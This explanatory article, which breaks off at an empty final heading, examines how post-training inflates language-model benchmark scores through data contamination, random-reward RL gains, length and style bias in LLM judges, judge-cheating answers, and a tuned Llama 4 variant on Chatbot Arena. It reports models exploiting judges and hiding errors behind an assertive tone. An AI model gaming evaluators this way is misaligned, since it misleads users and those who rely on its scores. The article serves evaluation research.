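Post-training data overlaps with benchmarks too. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia compared the post-training data for its newest open models with 30 benchmarks. The developers used an LLM judge to confirm suspected matches, including paraphrases and translations that a plain text search would miss. They removed 14,793 examples from the supervised fine-tuning data and 5,878 from the reinforcement learning data. These examples made up only about 0.09% of the data, but they matched 6% of the benchmark questions, across 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

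Even after cleaning the training data, a developer can still choose checkpoints by their benchmark scores, as the Nemotron developers point out. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, counts repeated use of the same held-out questions as a way for information about the test to reach a model. Suppose a developer has 20 equally good checkpoints, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top of the range that Lambert cites for Olmo 3. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 2.8 points too high on average.

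### Overlap in instruction and preference data

Alpaca and Vicuna, two early chat models from 2023, had SFT datasets small enough for people to search by hand. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) searched both datasets for examples of 16 tasks, most of them classification benchmarks, rather than for the test questions themselves.

Vicuna's training data contained 33 examples of RTE, which tests whether a passage supports a claim, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points higher on it than LLaMA, its base model. Alpaca's training data contained 8 examples of SST-2, which tests whether a film review is positive, and its score rose by 14.6 points. In all five cases where the training data contained more than one example from the benchmark, the score rose by 7 to 15 points. In the 18 cases where it contained none, the score fell 14 times, and the average change was about −2 points.

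The pattern is suggestive, but a handful of examples may not have caused the gains. Alpaca's largest gain, 24.2 points, came on a task for which Li and Flanigan found no examples, though they warn that such a search can miss examples in an unfamiliar format.

*Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) lists several larger public datasets that contain actual test questions. Evol CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, overlapped with 70.7% of HumanEval. NuminaMath-TIR overlapped with 18.2% of MATH, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, overlapped with 10.3% of MMLU.

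Preference data has the same problem. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 team found prompts from TruthfulQA in the widely used preference dataset UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) state in *UltraFeedback* that they included all of TruthfulQA's instructions because they wanted prompts that test truthfulness. GPT-4, not people, then rated four answers to each prompt. A developer who trains on these ratings and reports a higher TruthfulQA score has taught the model which answers to prefer on the test's own questions.

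Yet this overlap seems to have had little effect. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compares versions of the same SFT model, Tülu 2, trained on different parts of UltraFeedback.

| Preference data | Prompts | Truthfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 56.6 |
| TruthfulQA prompts only | 811 | 55.7 |
| FalseQA prompts only (questions with a false premise) | 2,339 | 60.8 |
| FLAN prompts only (public language tasks) | 20,939 | 62.4 |
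| All of UltraFeedback | 60,908 | 69.3 |

The TruthfulQA score rose after training on other questions but not after training on TruthfulQA's own. The table has no run on all the data except the TruthfulQA prompts, so those prompts may still have helped in combination with the rest. But DPO also raised Tülu 3's TruthfulQA score, even though its developers had removed overlapping data.

Removing overlap can raise a score. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that its preference data shared prompts with RewardBench, and that reward models retrained on a cleaned version scored higher than before. It also reports matches for 800 RewardBench prompts, more than a quarter of the benchmark, in another public preference dataset. Overlap therefore suggests that a score might be inflated, but finding out whether it is requires retraining without the overlap.

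### Giving every model the same practice

Practice at a task is harder to remove from training data than copied questions, because nobody can say exactly which text counts as practice. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead propose giving every model plenty of practice before the test.

They began with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers started to report putting instruction data into pretraining. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the formula

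$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ the computing power used in pretraining and $r$ the score from random guessing. Models score no better than guessing until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, and $\alpha$ is the rate at which they improve after that. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' lead at equal computing power. The lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K.

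The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each benchmark. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models had led by 7.3 points on MMLU, but after fine-tuning they trailed by 0.5. Their lead on GSM8K also became small and statistically insignificant. Some of the older models that caught up had started at the level of random guessing. The average model moved 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21.

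As a check, the researchers deliberately created the gap by fine-tuning the larger older models on the task data and comparing them with older models without this fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models' lead was much like that of the newer models, and it disappeared when both groups were trained further on the task.

In another experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested whether newer models led on MMLU because they had practised multiple-choice questions or because they had memorised the benchmark. ARC and HellaSwag, two other multiple-choice benchmarks, are normally scored by which answer text the model gives the highest probability, without showing it a list of lettered options. Newer models had no significant lead on these tests. When the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format, with four options to pick from, a lead of about the same size as on MMLU appeared. When they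 scored MMLU by the probability of the answer text, the lead there disappeared. Newer models had become better at answering multiple-choice questions, but there was little sign that they knew more or had memorised MMLU.

The newer models' lead on GSM8K may have reflected real mathematical skill. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches mathematics as well as a format, so the older models may then have acquired the same skill. The GSM8K estimate is also less precise than the MMLU estimate. In a second analysis, the remaining lead on GSM8K was 0.0 points with a standard error of 3.2, compared with a standard error of 0.9 on MMLU, so a true lead of 6 points on GSM8K is still possible.

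The remedy worked less well on some harder benchmarks. Newer models led on all five benchmarks that the researchers added. After the same fine-tuning, the lead disappeared on GPQA and MuSR, even though contamination was unlikely in either, since GPQA's makers restrict access to its questions and MuSR was very new. On MMLU Pro and the hardest part of MATH, the lead shrank by only 19% and 33%. One likely reason is that the fine-tuning questions didn't match the test. Most had four options, while MMLU Pro questions have ten. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining lead was no longer significant.

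They also repeated the main experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, with the same result. They suggest that chat models from early and mid-2023, such as Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, did worse on benchmarks partly because their developers were aiming at human preferences. Meta's Llama 2 report included no benchmark scores for the chat versions. Later developers openly aimed post-training at benchmarks as well as human preferences. If they are right, a gain in benchmark scores "after RLHF" is more likely to reflect training aimed at benchmarks in a model from 2025 than in one from 2023.

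### Using the remedy before and after RLHF

The same method could test one model before and after RLHF. A researcher would fine-tune copies of an SFT model and the RLHF model built from it on the same task data, then test the originals and the copies. Suppose the original SFT model scores 50 on a static benchmark and the original RLHF model scores 56. If both fine-tuned copies score 63, RLHF's gain came mostly from familiarity with the task. If the copies score 63 and 69, RLHF added something that fine-tuning on the task data couldn't supply.

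A tie would be hard to interpret, though, because the extra fine-tuning may also remove the effects of RLHF. Sainz and colleagues suspected a loss of this kind when they trained a chat model on plain Basque text. Having people compare the two fine-tuned copies as well would help. If they still preferred the copy that had been through RLHF, its effect would have survived, and the tie on the benchmark would be more informative.

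The method does not work for win rates. Practicing for AlpacaEval would mean training on answers that its judge prefers, which is already a form of preference training. Training on Arena prompts and votes is too. Practice also requires access to both models' weights and enough suitable data, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge may be expensive or unavailable.

Practice on other questions also does not equalise how well models recall memorised answers. An SFT model and its RLHF version inherit the same memorised answers from their base model, but later training might make one of them better at recalling those answers. Something like this may have happened in a different kind of reinforcement learning.

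### Better mathematics scores from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with RLVR. In some runs they replaced the usual answer check with a reward that had little or nothing to do with correctness. None of the rewards came from human feedback. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH.

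| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| A wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Training with random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo 2 models or made them worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models' training data, rewards not based on the correct answer changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

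Shao and colleagues, in their 2026 revision, attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm GRPO that limits how far an update can move the probability of a token. Without clipping, random rewards should push each habit up as often as down. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the rule pushed it back down, which is impossible. If it falls below 0.68, the rule pushes it back up. Over many updates, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write.

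The main dispute is over what Qwen was likely to write. Shao and colleagues point to the model's frequent use of Python to reason, although it couldn't run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it, and the share with code rose from 65% to over 90% during training. But this increase can account for only about half of the 21.4-point gain. If every answer had contained code and 60.9% of them had been right, the score would have risen by 11.5 points.

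In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the model was mainly recalling answers. They gave it the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often it reproduced the rest exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025 version) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

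Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, against 2.4% for Llama. It's hard to see how a model could do this without having seen the problems in training. The benchmarks whose problems Qwen could complete are also the ones where Shao and colleagues found large gains from random rewards.

Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps, which no model could have memorised, and trained Qwen on them. Rewarding correct answers improved its performance steadily. Rewarding answers at random gave unstable results with no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse. They conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's mathematical ability, explains the gains on MATH-500.

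The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is stronger than the evidence that this caused the whole gain. The long sums with decimal answers are newer than the competition problems, but they differ in other ways too. Wu and colleagues also had to give partial credit for close answers, because the model almost never got one exactly right.

Part of the gain may have come from the format alone. Qwen's base models scored much worse when Wu and colleagues put the question in the official chat template, and training with random rewards largely restored the score reached without the template. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also notes that changing the prompt can substantially shift Qwen-Math's starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed the baselines in several papers of this kind, argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a prompt with a few worked examples before anyone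 credits it with better reasoning.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines Qwen's internal layers and supports the view that training on spurious rewards activates stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls the question open and describes a third explanation, that strong models improve under random rewards whether or not they are contaminated. Proponents of this explanation found gains in models outside the Qwen family and calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to matter. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave an OLMo 2 model random rewards and replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. The outcome depended strongly on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the tokens. Apparently, an instruction alone can bring out useful habits that random updates then reinforce.

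RLHF experiments should include a control group. For example, a developer who sees higher mathematics scores after RLHF could train a second copy of the model on the same comparisons, but with the winners picked at random. If that copy improved as much, human preferences would not be the reason for the gain.

### Detecting contamination after reinforcement learning

Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so they look for traces of it in the model. Models tend to give higher probability to text they were trained on, and many methods rely on this. Researchers grade these methods by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen item from the training data above a randomly chosen item from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1.

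In *From Representation to Readout* (2026), researchers deliberately trained Qwen2-7B on part of MATH-500. A probability-based method for detecting the training questions had an AUROC of 0.491 before the training, 0.661 after one pass of SFT and 0.908 after two. When the model was trained on the questions with RLVR instead, such methods found little, because the reward never requires the model to reproduce the reference solution. Even so, accuracy rose to 17.0% on the questions used in training and fell to 8.8% on the others, which widened the gap from 0.9 to 8.2 points. The size of the effect is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 15.9 points.

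Reinforcement learning can also hide earlier contamination. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), SFT on benchmark questions inflated scores, and detectors could initially identify this contamination. After further training with GRPO, every detector did worse on every benchmark, although the model had retained the questions. Since developers normally run SFT before reinforcement learning, any contamination from SFT is harder to detect in the models they release. Benchmark questions introduced only during reinforcement learning did not significantly change scores in this study, perhaps because that training was short.

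These experiments used automatic rewards. RLHF with PPO would probably leave equally little evidence of overlap, since a reward model doesn't require a reference solution either. DPO trains on fixed answers, so it may leave clearer evidence.

Several groups have built detectors specifically for data used in reinforcement learning. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a method called Self-Critique and a test bed made partly by mixing half of the AIME 2024 and 2025 problems into a larger training set. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) looks for problems on which a model's lines of reasoning have become unusually similar. *LaRA* (2026) uses the activity of the model's layers, so outsiders can use it only if they have access to the weights.

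The LaRA team tested released models on 30 problems from each model's own training set and 30 from AIME 2026. A detector could do well on this test by telling the two sources apart, without recognising which problems the model had seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) identifies such differences as one of the main reasons contamination detectors fail.

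## AlpacaEval: a language model judging in place of people

A developer can fit a model to AlpacaEval by training the model to write the kind of answer the benchmark's judge tends to pick, even though there is no answer key that could leak into training data.

AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm and uses the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, an LLM judge compares the tested model's answer with a reference model's, presented in random order, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. In AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo replaces text-davinci-003 as the reference model and is also the judge.

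AlpacaEval's documentation advises against relying on it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model. Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* reports that the official leaderboard has not been updated since December 2024. Developers still run the test themselves, as the Apertus team did in 2026.

### Why preference-tuned models rose so fast

In Tülu 3, preference training raised AlpacaEval scores by about 20 points, more than any other score. Lambert explained such jumps in *How RLHF works, part 2*, a 2024 article in the Interconnects newsletter. In most of the popular preference datasets of the time, a model like GPT-4 had picked the winning answers, and it tended to pick those from OpenAI's models or similar to them. Many of the losing answers came from weaker open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Training on these pairs makes a model more likely to write in GPT-4's style, and GPT-4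 is also AlpacaEval's judge. The penalty for drift doesn't prevent this, because a model has enough parameters to change a great deal while staying within the limit.

Some papers reported that models with 7 billion parameters beat versions of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. Lambert considers such results meaningless as a guide to general use, where no model of that size could match GPT-4 at the time.

Lambert's textbook illustrates what preference training changes by comparing how Tülu 3 70B explains RLHF at two stages of training. After SFT, the model wrote four paragraphs of plain prose. After DPO, it gave a longer answer with bold headings, a five-point numbered list, and further lists of applications and challenges. Lambert finds the information in the two answers similar.

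### How much of the gain is length

Length is the easiest of these changes to measure. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its concise answers had a win rate of 22.9% against its ordinary ones, and its detailed answers had a win rate of 64.3%. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail also raised its win rate, from 15.7% to 24.4%.

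RLHF makes answers longer even when no one asks for longer ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied PPO to SFT models built on LLaMA 7B, using three preference datasets. To see how much of the increase in reward came from length, they grouped the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after PPO within each band.

| Preference data | Average length in tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
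|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (people's choices between answers to questions) | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| RLCD (machine-made preferences about conversations) | 59 → 94 | 27% |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 203 → 257 | 53% |

The 2% figure is shaky because few WebGPT answers from before and after PPO were of similar length. A stronger penalty for drift kept the lengths closer together, and the share was then 15%.

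Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gives the highest reward at a chosen target. The resulting models beat the SFT models about as often as ordinary PPO models did, with win rates of 56% versus 58% on WebGPT, 64% versus 63% on RLCD and 59% versus 58% on Stack. These comparisons were made by AlpacaFarm's simulated judges, which are themselves biased toward long answers.

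But the judges' preference for longer answers can't be the whole explanation. On RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer text than the length-only training (117 tokens against 98) but won only 52% of comparisons. The length-only training also stopped working on RLCD when the researchers removed the penalty for drift. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty discourages repetition, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive. If so, rewarding length alone can still improve an answer's content.

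In WebGPT, people had only a mild preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time. But among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward model was most confident about pairs in which people preferred the longer answer, and its most confident mistakes were on pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Because it favored length much more strongly than people did, a language model trained on its scores will write longer answers than the human labels justify.

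Better data can sometimes prevent this. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. PPO then produced answers shorter than the SFT model's, and the simulated judges preferred them to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. But on WebGPT, balancing left the reward model barely better than chance, at 52.6% accuracy, and on RLCD the reward model's scores still correlated closely with answer length.

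### Holding length equal

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval by estimating what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the reference answers. They fitted the judge's verdicts with a logistic regression, which can be written as

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi \gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the tested model's overall advantage over the reference model, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, and $\phi$ is the effect of length on the verdict. Because tanh levels off, extra length makes little difference once an answer is much longer than the reference. The last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted probability over all instructions with $\Delta$ set to zero,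 which removes the length term.

Suppose an SFT model writes answers as long as the reference answers and has a win rate of 30%. After RLHF, half of its answers are still that long and half are 600 characters longer. The standard deviation of the length differences is then 300, so the length feature is tanh(0) = 0 for the equal-length answers and tanh(2) = 0.96 for the longer ones. If the regression gives $\theta = -0.62$ and $\phi = 1.3$, and all instructions are equally hard, the model wins 35% of comparisons at equal length and 65% when its answer is longer. Its raw win rate is therefore 50%, and its length-controlled win rate is 35%. RLHF raised the raw win rate by 20 points but the length-controlled rate by only 5.

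Correcting for length changed the AlpacaEval leaderboard substantially. An open model from Snorkel AI, built with DPO and a reward model, wrote answers averaging 2,616 characters and had a raw win rate of 34.9%. GPT-4's June 2023 version averaged 1,140 characters and had a raw win rate of 15.8%. After the correction, their win rates were 30.0% and 30.2%, respectively. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate also varied less between concise and detailed answers, ranging from 41.9% to 51.6%.

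Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). These models range from very weak to very strong, which makes a high correlation easier to reach.

People share the judge's preference for longer answers, which the correction treats as a bias. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo answer the AlpacaEval instructions in three styles and compared the judge's win rates with those from human evaluators.

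| Style requested | People (%) | Judge, raw (%) | Judge, length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The raw scores are closer to the human scores in every row. Length control may therefore improve a ranking of many models but still underrate a single model's detailed answers, because it removes the effect of length even where people want the extra information.

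Hu and colleagues prefer to match lengths before judging. They had GPT-4 write reference answers in five length ranges, and GPT-4, again the judge, compared each tested answer with a reference from its own range. DPO's gain for Tülu 2 then fell from 4.7 to 3.2 points for the 7B model, from 6.5 to 5.1 for the 13B model and from 8.3 to 7.0 for the 70B model. Roughly 68 to 84% of the gain remained, so GPT-4's preference for these answers did not depend only on their length.

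The judge can still be fooled when win rates are controlled for length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that a system giving the same irrelevant answer to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

### Style and substance

In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues examined a similar benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, which has 500 questions and a GPT-4 model as judge. They edited one model's answers and measured how much its score dropped. The score fell 13% when they changed one important fact in each answer, 8% when they made the answers repetitive and bland, 63% when they compressed them, and 96% when they made them sarcastic. The judge evidently gave more weight to tone than to a serious factual error. But Feuer and colleagues did not show the edited answers to people, who might also reject an obnoxious answer and overlook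 a wrong fact.

They also asked judges to score five qualities separately. Across models, style correlated almost perfectly with the overall verdict (0.999). This is weaker evidence, because correctness also correlated strongly with the verdict (0.88), and models that are better in one respect tend to be better in others.

The paper's most useful result on the effect of preference training compares three SFT versions of Llama 3 8B before and after DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows the judge's scores and averages across 19 existing benchmarks with known answers.

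| Instruction data | Judge's score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu mix | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

The judge's score rose by half for one model and more than doubled for the other two, while knowledge fell slightly in all three. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judge's preferences do not correlate with safety, knowledge or instruction following. That is a little too strong for these three models, since the one whose score rose most also became clearly safer. But the decline in knowledge does not show up in the judge's scores.

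The pattern resembles InstructGPT's, where human approval rose while many static benchmark scores fell. A language model judge's scores may agree with people's preferences even when they differ from static benchmark scores. Among eight leading models, Feuer and colleagues found that Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.40 and 0.51 with two collections of static tests.

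### Errors that people miss too

If people share a judge's bias, a model that exploits it improves both its benchmark score and its agreement with people, even if its answers are no better. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a bias of this kind towards assertive answers.

The researchers had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some with a hidden instruction to sound cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, told to check claims on Google or Wikipedia, marked factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

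| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers (%) | Researchers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 answers per instruction, so their error rates are rough, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could be due to chance. The gap between the crowdworkers' rates and the researchers' is too large to be due to chance.

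Other crowdworkers gave each answer an overall score. Factual errors lowered these scores much less than refusals did, and assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. Assertive wording may raise the scores, or better answers may sound more assertive. The models scored lowest when they were instructed to sound cautious.

The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. At the same level of rated quality, Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, was more assertive than Cohere's Command models. But these models differ in many other ways, and Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. If the effect is real, replacing the LLM judge with human evaluators would not remove it, because they would make the same mistake.

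Lambert objects to the common dismissal of RLHF as "just style transfer". He argues that style can't be cleanly separated from information, and that people value style for its own sake, which is why a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller. He attributes the high Arena scores of Llama 3's chat models to their more succinct and clever style, and says that making a model more fun benefits its users.

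This is a good reply to anyone who treats every stylistic gain as fake. A recipe in numbered steps is easier to cook from than the same recipe in one long paragraph, and readers who know what has changed will still prefer it. The reply doesn't apply to a confident tone that hides an error, because readers who learnt of the error would change their minds.

It also doesn't justify the full rise in AlpacaEval scores. Lambert himself says that RLHF brought massive gains there without proportional gains on Arena, so the LLM judges rewarded the new style more than voters did. He cites Starling Beta, an open model from 2024, as an example of a better balance. PPO made its answers longer, and it rose ten places on Arena. He also notes that the Olmo 3 team passed over the checkpoints that LLM judges rated highest and released one that was better at mathematics, code and reasoning.

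### Judges that favour their own kind

An LLM judge can also have a bias that people don't share, such as a preference for text like its own. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that each judge favoured "student" models trained on its outputs. The effect was stronger for smaller students and for subjective questions. Many chat models learn from the outputs of a few leading models, so this bias could inflate many AlpacaEval scores. However, it doesn't seem to explain most of Tülu 3's gain, since preference labels from other companies' models worked about as well as OpenAI's.

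A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with a trusted "gold" score for that answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that judges also choose unreliably on questions too hard for them. It therefore measures how much more often a judge picks its own wrong answer than a wrong answer from a model of similar ability.

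With better controls, the bias looks less uniform. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) uses answers of equal quality and treats the bias as one that can run for or against a judge's own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections rather than written text, so that writing style could not reveal the author. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

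That experiment can't rule out bias on AlpacaEval, where a judge may respond to a familiar style even when the answers are unlabeled. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies that adjusted for quality and still found that judges preferred models from their own family. Dubois and colleagues ranked five models with each of three judges and found the effect too small to change the order. Claude 3 Opus even preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answers to its own.

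### How well newer judges match people

In AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of annotators about as often as another person did. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 open-weight judges on eight sets of human-labeled comparisons. They ran each comparison with the answers in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference based on an answer's position. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with the human label 69.7% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 64.6% of the time. On votes from Arena, the judges' average agreement with the human label was 61.6%.

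On the adversarial part of LLMBar, which deliberately pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks better, agreement fell to 45.6%, below chance. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9%. The median judge scored 89% on the easy comparisons, so a judge's score on ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to how it handles answers that only look good. Preference training can produce such answers if it rewards appearance.

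These averages include many small models, which can be particularly poor judges, so they may understate what the best judges can do. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B each score 300 answers three times. They gave the same score all three times for more than 90% of answers, but their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine people's ratings. The answers came from a tiny GPT-2 model, so the result may not hold for good answers.

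Mukherjee and Sitaram also found that judges often encode the right preference internally while giving the wrong verdict. They left the judges unchanged and trained a simple classifier on their internal activations, using human labels. On the adversarial LLMBar comparisons, the classifier picked the answer people preferred 84.6% of the time, partly because it had learned that shorter answers win on this test. After they removed the influence of length and other surface features, it still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when trained on shuffled labels.

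## Chatbot Arena: a benchmark made of human votes

Chatbot Arena uses human judges instead of an LLM, and the judges write the prompts themselves. Its scores therefore measure human approval directly, at least among visitors to the site. The scores can still be misleading, because a developer can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score, or train a model specifically to suit Arena's voters.

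### From votes to scores

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its first leaderboard used Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every game. The organisers later switched to the Bradley-Terry formula, which they fit to all the votes at once, counting ties as well as wins. They don't average each model's win rates, because that would overrate a model that happened to be matched against weak opponents.

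On Arena's scale, if models A and B have scores $s_A$ and $s_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

leaving ties aside. A lead of 10 points means winning 51.4% of votes, a lead of 50 points 57%, a lead of 100 points 64% and a lead of 200 points 76%. A model can therefore be many places ahead of another and still lose more than four votes in ten against it.

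The scores are also noisy. Near an even match, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about 7 rating points, so after $n$ votes a score has a standard deviation of roughly $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. Since November 2025, Arena has shown each model's rank alongside the best and worst ranks that the models' confidence intervals allow.

Arena's rankings also depend on who votes and what they ask. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena's users lean towards software developers, and the site doesn't accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters. A sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025, and mathematics and coding also became more common.

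Arena stops showing most older models to voters, so their scores rest on votes about older prompts, which makes comparisons over time less reliable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 205 of 243 public models had practically dropped out of the voting, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, withdrawing one just before the tasks changed produced a different ranking than keeping it. The simulated models had extreme strengths and weaknesses (one beat another 90% of the time on one task and 20% on the other), so real rankings probably shift less.

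### Llama 4: second place and 32nd place

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", as Arena was then known, in a launch statement quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reported that this score put the experimental version in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version from the one with that score.

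Arena's organisers responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. They wrote that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles and added the downloadable version to the site. *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* quotes Meta's spokesperson Ashley Gabriel, who said that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was a "chat optimized version" that also did well on Arena.

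The Decoder (2025), a technology news site, described the experimental version's answers in those battles as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the downloadable version came 32nd. The older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked above it.

The downloadable version ranked fairly high on an index that combines many benchmarks. It was 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*. The index and the Arena leaderboard cover different models, so the ranks are not directly comparable.

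Meta's statements don't explain how the training of the two versions differed, so the case can't isolate the effect of RLHF. But both versions were called Maverick, and Meta described one as optimised for chat. Tuning for conversation apparently moved a model about thirty places in a ranking based on human votes. Voters did prefer the chat version's answers, but the ranking misled readers because the model they could download gave different answers.

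### Choosing the best of many versions

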